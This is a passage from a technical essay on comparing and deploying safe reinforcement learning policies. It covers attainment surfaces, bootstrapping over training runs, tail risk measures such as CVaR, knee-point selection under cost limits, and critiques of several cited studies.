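The surface for one sweep out of five is the pooled front. Adding sweeps can raise this front but never lower it, which is another form of the selection bias. The surface for three out of five is the median, and more sweeps make it more precise without pushing it steadily upward. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) recommends the median surface as a summary and the levels on either side of it for an optimistic or pessimistic view.

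The median can also include sweep 5, in which no policy had a cost of 10 or less. Averaging the returns at that limit would require leaving this sweep out or assigning it an arbitrary value.

A surface combines results from different repetitions, so a single repetition may not reach all of its points. At each limit in the table, four of the five sweeps reached the value in the last row, but only sweeps 1, 2 and 3 did so at every limit. The second-order attainment function addresses this by giving the probability that a single repetition attains both of two goals.

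Training a conditioned policy once produces a front, which counts as one repetition. In a sweep, the experimenter has to form each repetition by taking one run from each setting. If the seeds are unrelated across settings, there are many equally valid ways to group the runs. Averaging the surfaces over many random groupings would keep the result from depending on any single grouping.

*Graphical Tools for the Analysis of Bi-objective Optimization Algorithms*, by López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete, presents software for drawing attainment surfaces for two objectives. Watanabe's package draws the median surface with a band around it. Watanabe limits the package to two objectives because attainment surfaces are hard to interpret with more, so a problem with several costs needs a different approach.

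An experimenter can compare two algorithms by drawing both median surfaces with their bands. According to *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016), this is a much better guide than comparing the best solutions found, which depend partly on chance. The paper also describes a significance test by Fonseca and colleagues that resembles the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard check for whether two samples come from the same distribution.

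No such test can make up for having very few runs. A permutation test, for example, shuffles the runs between the two algorithms and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. With three runs per algorithm, there are only 20 ways to form the two groups, and at least two of them give a difference as large as the observed one, because swapping the groups doesn't change its size. The p-value therefore can't fall below 0.1, even if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other.

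### Resampling whole runs

Attainment surfaces show how fronts vary. To attach an interval to a single number, such as a hypervolume or the cost at the knee, an experimenter can use the bootstrap, which treats the available runs as a stand-in for all possible runs:

1. At each setting, draw runs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original experiment. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all.
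2. Average the drawn runs at each setting, remove dominated points, and calculate the hypervolume and the knee. Use the new end points for the knee, but keep the hypervolume's reference point fixed.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the hypervolumes, and the share of repetitions in which each setting was the knee.

For the knee point, the share of resamples in which each policy is selected is more useful than an interval. A result such as "C in 80 per cent of resamples and B in 12 per cent" shows how secure the choice is, whereas an average of their costs might not match any policy.

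The unit of resampling has to be the training run. Episodes of one policy, checkpoints from one run and points from one conditioned network all share the random variation of a single training run, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (2026), for example, compares hypervolumes from an evolutionary policy search using the average and standard error over all runs and generations. Successive generations of one run are closely related, so a standard error that counts each separately will be too small. The first experiment had 30 runs per setting and the second had three. The paper sensibly calls the second experiment preliminary, but it also attributes that experiment's lower variance to a property of the task, for which three runs are weak evidence.

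Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) give an example of more careful practice in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They tested relabelling, a popular way of reusing old data, on networks that take a weighting of the objectives as input. Relabelling replaces the weighting that the network received with the trade-off it actually achieved. The experiments covered 36 combinations of four algorithms and nine simulated tasks, with 16 seeds for most comparisons and 32 for some.

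They compute their intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples and adjust for the number of comparisons. They report a difference in hypervolume only if its direction stays the same for two reference points and two ways of scaling the objectives. To claim that two methods perform equally well, they require evidence that the difference is smaller than half a standard deviation, not just a non-significant result.

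By these standards, relabelling made results worse in 19 of the 36 combinations and better in one. The largest losses were about four standard deviations, big enough to detect with only a few seeds. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. For a separate test of how to store the old data, Bonin and colleagues state that with 16 seeds they could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more. They found no harm from any storage method, but they could have missed a loss of half a standard deviation.

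Resampling cannot recover information that the original runs did not contain. If one training run in ten produces a reckless policy, an experiment with three runs has a 73 per cent chance of containing no such run, and every resample will then look safe. Three runs also give a crude interval for the mean. One resample in 27 consists of the best run three times, and another one in 27 consists of the worst run three times. Each share is more than the 2.5 per cent that the interval leaves out at each end, so the interval stretches from the worst run to the best.

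A narrow interval for hypervolume can also mislead because, as Watanabe shows, the choice of reference point can make the standard error extremely small. With the reference point at a cost of 500 and a return of zero, policy E alone accounts for 11,960 of the 12,655 units that A to E dominate. An error of 2 units in B's return then changes the total by less than 0.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent at a reference cost of 50. The interval at a reference cost of 500 would be narrow even if the part of the front within a cost limit of 25 were very uncertain.

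### Interquartile means and pessimistic scores

A few failed runs can dominate an average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues, who recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The survey reports that on Atari 100k, a set of video games with limited training, comparing averages from five runs per game produced false improvements more than half the time. We would expect a rate of about half for two equally good algorithms if we made no allowance for chance, since one of them nearly always scores higher. The survey also reports that several well-known improvements on this benchmark vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty.

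Spoor and colleagues' results for Ant at a limit of 400 show how much the choice of average can matter. The gradient update had an average return of 2,727, while the PID update averaged 2,204 with a standard deviation of 4,392. If a single failed run explains each method's spread, the published figures imply that the other nine runs had a return of about 3,061 with the gradient update and 3,593 with the PID update. The interquartile mean would then discard the failures and put the PID update first. It would be more useful to someone who can train several policies and discard the bad ones, whereas the ordinary mean matters more to someone who will train only once.

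Trimming is riskier for cost because it discards the highest-cost runs, which are the dangerous ones. In the possible HalfCheetah pattern, with seven runs at 18 and three at 903, removing the two lowest and the two highest lowers the average cost from 284 to 166. If only two runs had a cost of 903, the trimmed average would be 18. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends both robust averages and measures of the tail for safety-critical tasks. One tail measure is the conditional value at risk, the average of all costs at or above a chosen quantile. For the worst three of the ten runs, it would be 903. An experimenter can report the interquartile mean for return and a tail measure for cost, calculated over runs as well as over episodes.

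A simpler correction includes the spread in the score. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) developed SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns from human demonstrations of safe behaviour without seeing the costs. They tested it on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds and 40 test episodes. To rank algorithms, they divided the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage reduction in return, both relative to unconstrained SAC. They then repeated the calculation with one standard deviation added to every average cost and subtracted from every average return.

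On a Button task with a car-like robot, the correction reverses the order of SafeQIL and an imitation method called SAC-GAIL:

| | Cost | Return | Ratio from means | Ratio with standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 70.1 ± 73.0 | −3.8 ± 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| SAC-GAIL | 98.2 ± 81.5 | 0.1 ± 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros take this as a reason to prefer SafeQIL. Unlike a ratio of averages, the correction does penalise erratic methods. On the Point robot's Goal task, for example, SAC-GAIL reduces cost by 9 per cent on average, but its costs vary so much that its corrected figure is worse than SAC's.

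Three seeds per method are too few to settle a close comparison. The 95 per cent interval for SafeQIL's average cost extends from below zero to about 250, and SAC-GAIL's to about 300. A correction based on standard deviations from three runs is also very uncertain, so the order of the methods is not well established with or without it.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also describe the corrected costs as worst-case bounds, but if costs are normally distributed, about one run in six would exceed the mean by more than a standard deviation. The correction also assumes that high cost and low return occur together, which may not be realistic. In HalfCheetah, the high-cost runs may have had the highest returns, in which case a point with high cost and low return would match none of them. The correction applies to the baseline too, so a baseline whose cost varies widely between runs has a higher corrected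 cost, which makes every other algorithm's reduction in cost look larger.

### Equal seeds and equal tuning

Tuning an algorithm involves the same kind of selection as pooling runs. If an experimenter tries ten equally good configurations with one run each, the best will look 1.54 standard deviations better than average. With three runs each, the apparent advantage is still 0.89. Rerunning the chosen configuration with new seeds removes this advantage from the reported score.

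New seeds do not correct for unequal tuning effort, and a single setting can reverse a ranking, as PPO's clipping setting did in CRAX. A fair comparison therefore tests the same number of configurations for each algorithm, with the same number of seeds per configuration, and applies the same selection rule, such as the highest return within the cost limit. If one algorithm has more settings than another, the same number of configurations will cover them less thoroughly, but a user with limited time would face the same disadvantage.

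Bonin and colleagues avoided part of the problem by doing almost no tuning. Their repair for relabelling blends the requested weighting with the achieved one. They gave the achieved weighting a weight of 0.25 everywhere and kept the library's default settings for all four algorithms. They also fixed the criteria for success before first testing the repair, on seven combinations. The same blend then restored performance in 16 of the 19 combinations that relabelling had harmed. A weight tuned separately for each combination might have scored higher, but part of the gain would have come from selecting runs that did well by chance.

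## Choosing a policy to deploy

A fair comparison can identify a good algorithm, but someone deploying a robot still has to choose one of the policies the algorithm produced. How much the knee point should influence that choice depends mainly on whether a cost limit already exists.

### When the limit is fixed

With a fixed limit, the answer is the feasible policy with the highest return, wherever the knee happens to be. The knee is then only information about the limit. On the invented front from A to E, where C is the knee, the gap between the knee and the solution means something different at each limit:

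| Limit | Best feasible policy | Compared with the knee, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | B | C has 8 more units of return and 10 more units of cost |
| 25 | C | the knee is the solution |
| 30 | D | C has 0.5 less return and 10 less cost |
| 40 | E | C has 2 less return and 20 less cost |

At a cost limit of 40, the knee lies below the limit, so a safety margin sacrifices little return. Moving from E to C halves the cost and reduces the return by 8 per cent. E is still the better policy if harm below the limit really doesn't matter, but few requirements are that exact, and a real environment may be more dangerous than the simulator.

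When the limit is 10, the knee point, C, lies above it. Doubling the limit would raise the best return by half, from 16 to 24. Whoever set the limit may want to know this, but C remains infeasible until they change it. Moving from B to A to leave a margin below the limit would lose more than a third of the return.

Some margin is necessary simply because cost is an estimate. Suppose we test a finished policy for m fresh episodes and its cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of s. We can be about 95 per cent confident that its true average is below

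measured average + 1.645 s/√m.

With s = 20, a policy with a measured value of 24 needs about 1,080 episodes to bring this bound down to 25, while C, with a measured value of 20, needs 44. A policy well inside the limit is therefore safer and takes far fewer episodes to verify.

We can combine limit, margin and knee in a simple rule:

1. Discard every policy whose upper bound on cost exceeds the limit.
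2. Find the highest return among the rest.
3. Among policies whose return is within a tolerance of that value, take the one with the lowest cost.

With 100 episodes per policy, s = 20 and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the margin is 3.3 units. At a limit of 40, the first step removes E. D then has the highest return, but C is within 5 per cent of it, so the rule selects C. At a limit of 25, C passes with a bound of 23.3 and is selected again. At a limit of 10, only A passes. The third step tends to select a policy near a knee because return falls quickly to the left of it, although the rule never calculates the knee. The tolerance has to be set before anyone sees the results, or it could be chosen to justify a favourite policy. Testing five candidates also raises the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes by luck. Raising the factor from 1.645 to 2.33 would keep that chance below 5 per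 cent.

*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, a 2026 paper on adjusting a finished policy without retraining it, measures how much is lost by selecting a policy under a limit. A setting α controls how strongly the adjustment changes the policy's actions, and a budget limits how far the new policy may depart from the old one. The paper compares the α chosen under the budget with the best choice in hindsight. On recorded data from the HalfCheetah task, the loss was small for every budget and zero for the loosest. Across four tasks, the rule typically chose a setting next to the best one. Because the budget limits change in behaviour rather than harm, these results are evidence about selecting a policy by a limit, not about safety.

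### When the limit is soft or unknown

Without a firm limit, the knee is a reasonable first proposal to put to whoever bears the risk. People often find it hard to state a price for harm, but they can compare two policies. Starting from C, we could ask:

- Would you give up 8 units of return to avoid 10 units of cost?
- Would you accept 20 more units of cost for 2 more units of return?

Someone who answers no to both questions values avoiding a unit of cost at between 0.1 and 0.8 units of return. If that value is the same at every level of cost, C is the best policy for them. Someone who answers yes to the first question moves to B and is then asked whether they would give up 6 units of return to avoid 5 units of cost. The knee is an efficient place to start because it suits a wide range of exchange rates. D should also be an option for people for whom harm rises sharply above a cost of 30.

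The acceptable exchange rate between return and safety cost depends on who is asked. A delivery company profits from a faster robot while pedestrians face most of the collision risk, so the company's preferred rate is a poor guide to what pedestrians would accept. Pedestrians also need to see the safety cost in familiar terms, such as collisions per thousand trips. A knee point can shift with the choice of end points and can be misplaced when it is estimated from only a few runs, so the proposal should also include the neighbouring policies on the front.

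Pinterest has used a knee in this way, though for engagement and not for safety. Its home feed ranks images, called Pins, by a weighted sum of predicted user actions. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, trained an agent to choose two of the weights afresh for each request. One weight applies to saved Pins and the other to views of related Pins. With seven possible values for each weight, the agent has 49 options. A network predicts both outcomes for every option, and the agent picks the highest value of

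α × predicted related views + (1 − α) × predicted saves.

Changing α requires no retraining, so one network yields a whole front, although a weighted sum can reach only supported points. The researchers estimated each policy's results from traffic in which the system had chosen among the 49 options at random. They counted only the requests where the random choice matched the policy's, on average one in 49.

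Zhou and colleagues picked three policies from this front for live tests on users: a knee point and two policies near the ends. All three came from the part of the front where neither objective was predicted to fall below its level under the existing system. They report that the offline estimates reliably predicted the live changes, and that the method raised successful sessions, a core engagement measure, by 0.13 per cent over the baseline. The system is now in production.

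The live tests checked the predictions, which many studies of fronts never do. But they give little evidence about whether a knee is the right compromise between benefit and harm, because both objectives were benefits to the company. The choice was also restricted to predicted improvements, so nobody had to accept a loss on one objective for a gain on the other.

A different selection rule can also lead to a very different policy. Paparella, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation*, compared several rules on models that rank search results using sets of decision trees, where ranking quality trades off against computing time. A rule that picks the largest hypervolume and a knee rule based on utility both selected a model with 300 small trees. Two other rules, the smallest distance to the ideal point and the highest weighted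 mean, selected one with 878 larger trees, which scored less than 1 per cent higher on quality and took more than eight times as long per document.

When the researchers added energy use as a third objective, the utility rule's choice changed from the fastest of the selected models to a tie between the two slowest. They had not scaled the objectives in this experiment, so quality, which had much larger values, dominated every sum. As a result, time and energy had almost no effect on the rules that blend objectives.

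Paparella and colleagues propose a rule that gives each user or query a separate ideal point and measures how far the model falls short of it. For book and music recommendations, they inferred from past behaviour how much each user liked obscure items. The choice therefore takes account of individual preferences, but only as the designer inferred them. None of these cases compares the knee with the policy that the affected people would have chosen themselves, so they do not directly test Deb and Gupta's claim that users almost always prefer the knee.

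### When the front is straight

A straight front has no knee. Suppose return is 10 plus half the cost, for costs from 0 to 40. Someone who would give up 0.4 units of return to avoid one unit of cost prefers the policy with a cost of 40, while someone who would give up 0.6 units prefers the policy with no cost. No constant exchange rate singles out a policy in between, so people who disagree slightly about the rate can prefer very different policies.

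The Button task in Spoor and colleagues' experiments is close to this. Between the best results at its two limits, each additional unit of return came with about 3.5 more units of cost. On such a front, the honest procedure is to state the exchange rate, say who chose it, and let others object. A cost limit also settles which policy to deploy, as long as it is clear that choosing the limit means deciding how much harm to accept.

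Many scoring systems already contain such a rate. The NeurIPS 2026 Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in controlling simulated heating and ventilation, weights discomfort at 0.6, and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) asked what comfort costs in these buildings. They used model predictive control, in which a controller predicts the effect of each possible action and applies the best one. One version had to keep every room within its comfort band whenever possible. The other could let rooms leave the band but incurred a penalty with weight w when they did.

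On the 30 training scenarios, lowering w from 10,000 to 3,000 had these effects per step, in thousandths of a point:

| | w = 10,000 | w = 3,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort, weighted by 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.04 | +0.88 |
| Energy and carbon, weighted | 8.32 | 8.10 | −0.22 |

Dividing 0.88 by the comfort weight of 0.6 gives 1.47 units of unweighted discomfort, and accepting that discomfort saved 0.22 units of energy and carbon. The shadow price of comfort, meaning the energy and carbon needed to provide one more unit of it, was therefore about 0.15, measured as the slope of the front between two settings. The competition's weight on comfort is about four times that, so it is right to treat comfort as a firm requirement.

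The researchers then rescored the same runs with lower weights on discomfort. This was possible because the controllers don't depend on the score. Below a weight of about 0.15, a suitable penalty did better than the firm requirement, by up to 28 per cent at a weight of 0.006. Whether to treat comfort as a firm requirement or trade it off against other goals therefore depended on whether people weighted discomfort above or below that threshold.

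Chen and colleagues also checked the choice of weight on 48 simulated buildings that they had not used to make it. The best weight on the training buildings, 10,000, had scored 0.2 per cent better there than the firm requirement. On the new buildings it scored 3.9 per cent worse on average and 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, but no different in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. Unlike a limit on room temperature, the weight has to be adjusted for climate and construction, because a weight that was high enough in one building was too low in another.

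That check concerned a controller that plans with a model, but the same paper also trained PPO in three ways. With a fixed penalty, PPO never learned to satisfy the comfort requirement. Replacing each action with the nearest one predicted to keep the room comfortable worked from the start, but the policy got worse with longer training, and a Lagrangian version of PPO overtook it. This ranking is uncertain because the longest training had only two runs per method.

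Sometimes a further requirement limits which policies can be deployed. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), PPO gave a front point that favoured comfort, and SAC one that favoured energy savings. Both dominated a simple rule-based controller, though according to the paper the gains over a well-tuned one would probably be smaller. The safety certificate is for a third policy, PPO retrained with a weight of 0.99 on comfort, because policies that save more energy run closer to the comfort limits and react more abruptly to small changes in temperature. The certificate relies on smooth behaviour, so only a policy that strongly favoured comfort qualified, even if a resident would have preferred a different trade-off.

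### When average cost is the wrong axis

All of these choices assume that the cost axis measures the harm people care about. The two policies from the start, which both average a cost of 20, show how it can fail:

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | always 20 | 0 in nine out of ten, 200 in the tenth |
| Average cost | 20 | 20 |
| Share of episodes with a cost above 100 | 0% | 10% |
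| Average over the worst tenth of episodes | 20 | 200 |

If a cost of 200 means a wrecked robot or an injured person, the average is the least useful of the three measures.

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds a threshold, for example by requiring P(C > 100) ≤ 0.01. It is simple to explain, but it does not limit how far the cost can exceed the threshold. If the erratic policy's worst cost rose from 200 to 2,000, its probability of exceeding 100 would still be 10 per cent.

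Conditional value at risk, the tail average, does register the difference. Over the worst share 1 − β of episodes, it is

CVaR_β(C) = min over t of [t + E(max(C − t, 0))/(1 − β)].

With β = 0.9, this gives 200 for the erratic policy and 20 for the steady one. If the worst cost rose to 2,000, it would give 2,000.

Changing how cost is measured can change both the front and its knee. Suppose that C is the erratic policy and that A, B, D and E each have the same cost in every episode. If cost is averaged over only the worst tenth of episodes, C's cost rises to 200 and the others' costs don't change. D now dominates C, with a slightly higher return and a cost of 30. The new front therefore excludes only C, the policy someone would have deployed by choosing the knee of the average-cost front. The distance rule now makes B the knee, and B is also the best policy within a cost limit of 25.

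The choice of risk measure also affects whether the true front can have dents. A chance constraint limits the average of a signal that is 1 in a bad episode and 0 otherwise, so a coin toss between two policies has the average of their probabilities. The argument against dents therefore still applies if policies can keep track of the cost so far. It does not apply to conditional value at risk. If we choose D or E by a fair coin before each episode, the worst tenth of episodes all come from E, so the tail cost is 40. The average return is 25.25, below E's 26, so E dominates the coin toss. A dent in a front that uses conditional value at risk may therefore be real, even if training was perfect.

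Tail measures also need more test episodes. With 100 episodes, the average over the worst tenth uses only ten of them. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 is severe requires about 3,000 test episodes with no severe ones.

The experiments with SHAPO include a rare look at the distribution of cost across episodes. Mani and colleagues wanted to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce an episode with a very high cost. In two simulated walking tasks, where each fall counts as a violation, average cost decreased during training both with and without SHAPO, but the upper end of the distribution decreased consistently only with SHAPO. For the four-legged Ant, they report the 95th percentile, the cost that 95 per cent of episodes do not exceed. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, that percentile stayed near 1, so they report the 80th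 instead.

This usefully supplements a front of averages but provides only modest evidence about catastrophic harm. The 80th percentile leaves out the worst fifth of Walker2d's episodes, where a severe risk would be. If a fall ends the episode, as it usually does in these tasks, the cost of an episode can only be 0 or 1. The average is then the share of episodes with a fall, which determines every percentile. A test with a wide range of costs per episode would provide better evidence about rare disasters. The distributions also describe learning, so a designer would still have to measure the tail of the final policy's cost distribution.

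### Choosing a target under a safety guarantee

Testing whether a policy is safe can itself cause harm. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), which first trains one constrained decision transformer on recorded episodes. Choosing a policy then means choosing the transformer's two inputs, a target return and a target cost.

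The obvious choice is to set the target cost to the limit and the target return to the highest in the data. In tests of this choice, the measured cost sometimes exceeded the target and sometimes fell far below it. PLS instead learns from trials how targets relate to results:

1. Begin with targets already known to be safe, such as a target cost between 0 and 5.
2. Run the policy and measure its return and cost.
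3. Fit a Gaussian process to each, a statistical model that predicts the result for untried targets together with its uncertainty.
4. Treat a target as safe only if an upper bound on its cost is within the limit.
5. Among safe targets, try the most uncertain ones that could enlarge the safe set, until little uncertainty remains.
6. Then look for the highest return within the safe set.

The upper bound is the predicted cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. For trial number j, this multiple is

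√(2 log(|Z| j² π²/(6Δ))),

where |Z| is the number of candidate targets, Δ is the permitted probability of failure, and π is the number 3.14…. With 100 candidates and Δ = 0.05, it is about 4 in the first trial and 5 in the tenth, so PLS begins very cautiously.

Wachi and colleagues prove that every policy tried in this way has an average cost within the limit, with probability at least 1 − Δ. They also prove that the method eventually finds nearly the best target that it can reach safely. The proofs require a safe starting point, normally distributed errors, and a cost that changes only gradually as the targets change. A separate theorem, which justifies using Gaussian processes, assumes that the environment is almost deterministic, that the data cover the requested results, and that the network can represent the right behaviour. The researchers point out that a nearly optimal target does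 not guarantee a nearly optimal policy, because the network itself may be poor.

They tested PLS on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 20 and five runs per method:

| Method | Tasks with average cost within the limit | Tasks with the highest return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PLS | 9 | 7 |
| CPQ | 8 | 0 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 7 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 0 |
| CCAC | 4 | 0 |
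| BEAR-Lag | 3 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 0 |

CPQ, which treats actions missing from the data as unsafe, stayed within the cost limit almost as often as PLS but usually earned little return. The comparison between PLS and the ordinary constrained decision transformer is the most informative, because they use the same network and differ only in their targets. On Ant-Circle, PLS's targets lowered the cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit, while the scaled return fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. On Hopper, the usual targets were too conservative, and PLS raised the return from 0.68 to 0.83 while staying well within the limit.

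However, PLS had an advantage because only it could run trials in the test environment. A designer who simply lowered the target cost after a few bad trials might have removed some of the difference.

The same networks also met a limit of 40 on all nine tasks, with new targets and no retraining. On Ant-Run, though, the scaled return fell from 0.78 to 0.70 when the limit rose from 20 to 40. If the scale was the same in both tests, the search missed a better choice, because the targets that met the limit of 20 also met the limit of 40.

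The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the proof. The proof extends safety from tested targets to untested ones using a constant L, which bounds how quickly cost can change between neighbouring targets. The experiments set L to zero, so safety depended on the Gaussian process having realistic error bars. The researchers acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur.

The guarantee is also limited to average cost. Each trial consisted of 20 episodes, and the erratic policy would have a 12 per cent chance of incurring no cost in any of them. Its costs are far from normally distributed. PLS could in principle search for targets with a low tail cost, but the trials would have to be much longer, and the theorem linking targets to average results would no longer justify the model.

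### Keeping several policies

If conditions change during use, a designer may not have to choose a single point on the front. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz, 2024) describes a catalogue of controller settings for a simulated Volkswagen T7 following a racing line. The researchers searched for settings that gave small errors in position and speed, and discarded any that broke limits on acceleration or strayed too far from the line. To keep the catalogue varied, they kept the best setting for each objective, then grouped the rest into clusters and kept one from each. A reinforcement learning agent then picked a new setting every 1.6 seconds, based on the road ahead.

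The trained agent learned to use some settings on straights and others in curves, and it achieved a better trade-off than any single setting on the front. This was possible because the front covered only controllers with fixed settings. The researchers then tested the agent on a simulated Las Vegas track that they had not used for tuning or training, and it again did better than the fixed settings. An agent trained only on that track did slightly better still.

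A catalogue of policies taken from a front should be tested for switching between policies, even when each policy is safe on its own, because a switch can leave the system in a state that the next policy would never have reached by itself. Zarrouki and colleagues conclude that their catalogue makes even an untrained agent safe, since every setting in it is safe on its own. In their tests, an untrained agent performed about as well as an expert's manual tuning. The simulated laps show no sign of a problem with switching, but they do not rule one out.
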